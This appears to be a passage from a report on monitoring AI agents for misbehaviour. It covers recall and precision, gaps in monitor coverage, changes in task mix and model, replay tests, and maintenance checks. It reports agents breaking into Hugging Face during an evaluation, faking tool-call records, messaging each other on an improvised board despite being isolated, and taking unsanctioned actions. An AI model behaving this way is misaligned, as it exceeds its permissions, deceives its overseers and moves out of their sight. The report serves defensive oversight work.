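| A reviewer escalates it | 67% | 18 |

The monitor's recall is 80%, but the company acts on only 36% of the misbehaviour. The later stages therefore matter as much as the monitor, and they may get less testing. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom also work at GovAI, cite Anthropic's statement that it has not extensively evaluated human review or the stage that summarises transcripts. Anthropic also says it occasionally updates its filters without checking how this affects recall.

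More reviewers would help with the last row only if they had time to read carefully, so GovAI's figure for escalated attacks partly measures their workload. If reviewers escalate most synthetic attacks when they have 20 alerts to read but far fewer when they have 200, the alert budget is too large. A company could test for this by slipping synthetic attacks into the queue on quiet and busy days.

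GovAI also recommends reporting how long it takes to detect an attack. Overall recall can hide a backlog, since an alert that nobody reads for a month still counts as a detection. Finally, it recommends making synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might attempt.

The first row of the table is easy to overlook because an unmonitored transcript has no score and will not appear in any sample of unflagged ones. A METR researcher's three weeks of testing in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic's monitoring was missing the activity of subagents, the helpers that a main agent launches. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

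Both companies have since extended their monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* provides part of what GovAI asked for by listing how much of each type of traffic the company's two offline monitors read. One of them reads every response produced with extended reasoning in the company's common agent software.

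Even a transcript that reaches a reviewer may be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts because the agents' computing environments had been reset or had shut down early. Some agents had also learned to fake the record of their tool calls, so in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, the commands and results did not match what the agents had done.

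## Rechecking the monitor when tasks or agents change

A company's estimates of precision and recall remain accurate only while its agents do similar work in a similar way. Even if the rules stay fixed, so that there is no concept drift, the company may give its agents different tasks or adopt a new model that does the same tasks differently. Either change can affect the number of alerts, but they call for different responses.

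### The same agents on different tasks

Suppose 0.05% of routine coding runs trigger alerts, compared with 0.55% of runs that involve infrastructure, such as servers and access rights. At first, 90% of the work is coding and 10% is infrastructure. Later, coding falls to 30% and infrastructure rises to 70%.

before: 0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 0.55% = 0.10%

after: 0.30 × 0.05% + 0.70 × 0.55% = 0.40%

The overall alert rate has quadrupled, although no agent behaves differently on either kind of task. With 100,000 transcripts a day, the full results might look like this:

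| | Transcripts | Bad | Bad and flagged | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 90,000 | 30 | 27 | 45 | 60% | 90% |
| Infrastructure, before | 10,000 | 20 | 13 | 55 | 24% | 65% |
| All work, before | 100,000 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 80% |
| Coding, after | 30,000 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 60% | 90% |
| Infrastructure, after | 70,000 | 140 | 91 | 385 | 24% | 65% |
| All work, after | 100,000 | 150 | 100 | 400 | 25% | 67% |

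Precision and recall are the same as before within each kind of work, but both have fallen overall because the monitor is worse at judging infrastructure runs than other runs. If reviewers can still read only 100 alerts a day, the company has to raise the threshold, and recall will fall further.

To see how much of an increase comes from the mix of work, the company can apply the old mix to the new alert rates. Here the result is 0.10%, so the whole increase comes from the mix. A result of 0.15% would mean that the alert rate had also changed within at least one kind of work. A steady overall rate can also hide a change. If the company stopped its infrastructure work just as the alert rate for coding doubled to 0.10%, the overall rate would stay the same.

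This calculation assumes that the agents behave as they did before on each kind of task, which is less likely if the tasks are new to them. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model learned to manage customer records by imitating either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. On familiar tasks, its error was similar with both teachers (16.5 and 15.8). On new tasks, its error rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one. An agent may therefore remain competent on new tasks while becoming less careful.

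Impossible tasks may also provoke misbehaviour. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an unsanctioned message board. A company that splits its alert rates only into "coding" and "infrastructure" would miss a difference like this, so it should also record whether the agent could complete the task.

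### A new model on the same tasks

Different models can behave very differently on the same task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 19 actions came from only ten runs, and comparing the two models' rates would require knowing how many runs each model had.

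A company can make a fairer comparison by rerunning a sample of past tasks with both the old and the new model. Each run should start with the same files, tools and permissions, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The company should rerun the old model instead of relying on its original transcripts, because the surrounding software may have changed since they were recorded.

Suppose the company replays 10,000 infrastructure tasks. The first row shows the old model's results, and the other rows show four possible results for the new model.

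| Model | Bad runs | Bad and flagged | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 13 | 55 | 24% | 65% |
| New model misbehaves twice as often | 40 | 26 | 68 | 38% | 65% |
| New model uses harmless but unfamiliar methods | 20 | 13 | 110 | 12% | 65% |
| New model misbehaves less | 6 | 4 | 46 | 9% | 67% |
| New model misbehaves as often, but less obviously | 20 | 4 | 46 | 9% | 20% |

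The alert rate alone would be a poor guide, because it rises most when the new model is just unfamiliar. Reviewers can read the alerts to tell that case from a real increase in misbehaviour. They can't tell the last two rows apart this way, because each has 46 alerts, four of them real. Those rows differ only in the number of misses, which is two in one and 16 in the other.

A random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would probably contain neither of the two misses and only one or two of the 16. A replay is better because the company controls the copied system and can check its state after each run. For example, a program can check whether the agent disabled logging or gave itself new access rights, without relying on the transcript. These checks will miss harms they weren't written to detect, and the new model may recognise the replay as a test.

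Replays are less informative when alerts are rare. In 10,000 coding tasks, the old model would trigger about five alerts. If the new model triggered ten, the difference could easily be due to chance, since two equally well-behaved models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The company would have to replay more tasks or compare the monitor's scores across all the runs.

A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (its standing instructions). A replay with different instructions could therefore be a poor guide to the deployed agent's behaviour. Changing those instructions is also a reason to recheck the monitor,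 even if the model stays the same.

An agent can start working differently while its alert rate stays steady. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which an applicant might learn to exploit. The paper proposes tracking changes in the agent's stated reasoning, but acknowledges that the underlying process may change even if the stated reasoning doesn't.

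### How monitors perform on unfamiliar data

Researchers recognised the problem of changing conditions before language models were commonly used as agents. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Müller, Illium and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, such as robots and self-driving cars. They argued that a mismatch between training and deployment would be "not the exception but the rule", and called changing conditions a key challenge for future detectors.

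Müller and colleagues thought that existing tests avoided this challenge. Researchers added random noise to what an agent saw, or turned the picture upside down, and checked whether a detector noticed. An image detector that knew nothing about agents could probably notice these changes too. Müller and colleagues wanted anomalies that belong to the agent's surroundings, such as road workers or an unfamiliar traffic sign. They also wanted detectors to cope with conditions that change gradually, or that the agent changes itself. In one example, a robot drives into a shelf that somebody has moved, and the fallen products then block its way.

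They define the detector's job as telling familiar contexts from unfamiliar ones:

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′

Here p is the detector's estimate of how likely a context is. A company could use such a detector to flag kinds of work that the monitor has never been tested on. It would not detect the shift from coding to infrastructure, because both were already familiar. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a detector called DEXTER, which identified anomalies across the paper's test scenarios better than earlier methods.

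*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* reports the largest of the recent transfer tests for language-model agents. The researchers tuned monitors only on two sets of synthetic transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 runs in which agents worked with real code. For one set of 1,000 transcripts, called STRIDE, a language model wrote each transcript from start to finish. For the other, Gloom, an agent worked in an environment that a second model simulated. The test covered five environments and three agent models, and the monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. A program checked whether each act of sabotage had succeeded, so the labels did not depend on a language model's judgment.

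The researchers tried 15 sets of monitoring instructions with three language models and kept the combination that did best on the synthetic data. The score was average recall across false positive rates from 0% to 20%, so a perfect monitor would score 1 and guessing would score 0.1. The monitor chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 in the test, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866.

People rewrote the instructions after studying the monitors' mistakes, and optimisation programs did the same automatically. With one exception, this further tuning didn't improve results on the test environments and sometimes made them worse, apparently because the instructions had begun to fit quirks of the synthetic data. Tuning a monitor on 1,000 other runs from the test environments gave a score of 0.81, no better than tuning on synthetic transcripts. The researchers conclude that the difference between synthetic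 and realistic data cannot fully explain why the scores stopped improving, though they tried only a limited procedure on the realistic runs.

This is encouraging for a company that has no real examples, but the test was easier than deployment. Half the runs contained sabotage, which the agents had been told to commit. The researchers also left out about 49% of the runs in which agents were given such instructions, because the agent had not completed the sabotage, so the monitors never had to recognise a failed attempt. A company that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.06% learns little from an average over rates up to 20%.

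Results are weaker in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), which tests monitors on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. At a 1% false positive rate, a guard model (one that classifies outputs as acceptable or not) caught 38.8% of cases. Combining several guard models did not help, but adding two detectors of unusual text raised recall to 44.8%. One uses the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, and the other measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding them raised recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%, so such detectors may help less when a company can handle only a few alerts.

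Checks that an agent writes for itself may be particularly unreliable when conditions change. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes 35 programs, written by seven models, that adjust a service's computing capacity to demand. Eighteen included checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. After one change made all 35 programs fail, 61% of those with checks raised no alarm. At every severity of change with enough failures to measure, the share of failures missed was at least 20 percentage points higher for the programs' own checks than for a general monitor. The programs failed at their task rather than misbehaving, but the results are still a reason not to rely on safeguards that an agent designed for the conditions it expected.

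### A maintenance routine

The monitor can change too, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in alerts. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* reports that its developers found Google's models tended to give higher suspicion scores than OpenAI's. A company that switches the model behind its monitor but keeps the old threshold may see a jump in alerts that has nothing to do with its agents. The following checks help to separate the possible causes:

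| Check | When to run it | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score a fixed set of old transcripts again | Every month, and after any change to the monitor | The monitor has changed |
| Replay the same tasks with the old and new models | Before adopting a new model | The agent has changed |
| Compare alert rates within each kind of task | Every week | Something other than the task mix has changed |
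| Label a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts | After each model change, and at regular intervals | Precision or the rate of misses has changed |

The fixed set should contain misbehaviour, ordinary work and harmless runs that look strange, such as the agent that runs its tests forty times. Nobody should use it to revise the monitor's instructions. The company should first run the monitor on the set several times to learn how much the results vary by chance. It can add transcripts from new agents later, but should report results on the original ones separately so that the comparison stays valid.

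Alert rates by task type also vary by chance. If runs are independent and coding tasks average 15 alerts a day, a given day will usually have between 8 and 23. A doubling would show up within a day or so, but a 25% rise would take a week or more. Infrastructure tasks average 385 alerts a day, so the company could detect a 25% rise within a single day.

The company can't wait for an announced change before rechecking the monitor. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that one agent's results shifted between batches although nobody had released a new version. Possible causes include an unlogged change, different inputs, and a vendor's update to the model under the same version name.

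Fresh labels should cover more than the cases where reviewers and the monitor already disagree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewing only those cases measures trouble the system has already detected. The paper recommends having people review a sample on an ongoing basis and storing the threshold and the grader's version with each sample. Records for an agent monitor should also include the agent's model and the date of the written definition. Reviewers should not know which model produced a transcript, since they may expect a new model to be better or worse. If the company uses newly labelled runs to update its baseline, it should first remove misbehaviour from them.

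When the definition changes, the company should score the fixed transcripts under both the old and new versions to see how many extra alerts come from the new wording. Each old label should keep the date of the definition the reviewer used.

The company also needs a rule for adding unforeseen behaviour to its lists. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on a board they had improvised. OpenAI reports that one of its teams had noticed an agent using such a board in late May, and that a security alert led responders to the board on 27 June. The responders advised that the evaluation could continue, and in early July the incident-response leaders still did not recognise the board's significance.

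People had noticed the behaviour, so the rule should specify who decides what happens next and how soon. For example, one confirmed case could be enough to trigger a review if the behaviour might cause serious harm, while minor behaviour might require three cases from separate tasks. A named person would then have a week to add the behaviour to the definition or record why not. A serious case should also go straight to someone who can stop the agents, without waiting for the definition to change.

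The new entry should describe both what counts as suspicious and what looks similar but is allowed. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this on 2,643 synthetic tool calls with 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised recall by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models and reduced false alarms on 21. On 16 new scenarios, recall improved for 22 of the 23. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with an interest in such tools. In *Hodoscope*, by contrast, adding six examples of cheating made the strongest monitor worse. The counterexamples may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and models, so a company should test each new entry on its own transcripts.

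Once the entry works, the company should use it to search old transcripts. OpenAI did this after the break-in and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.
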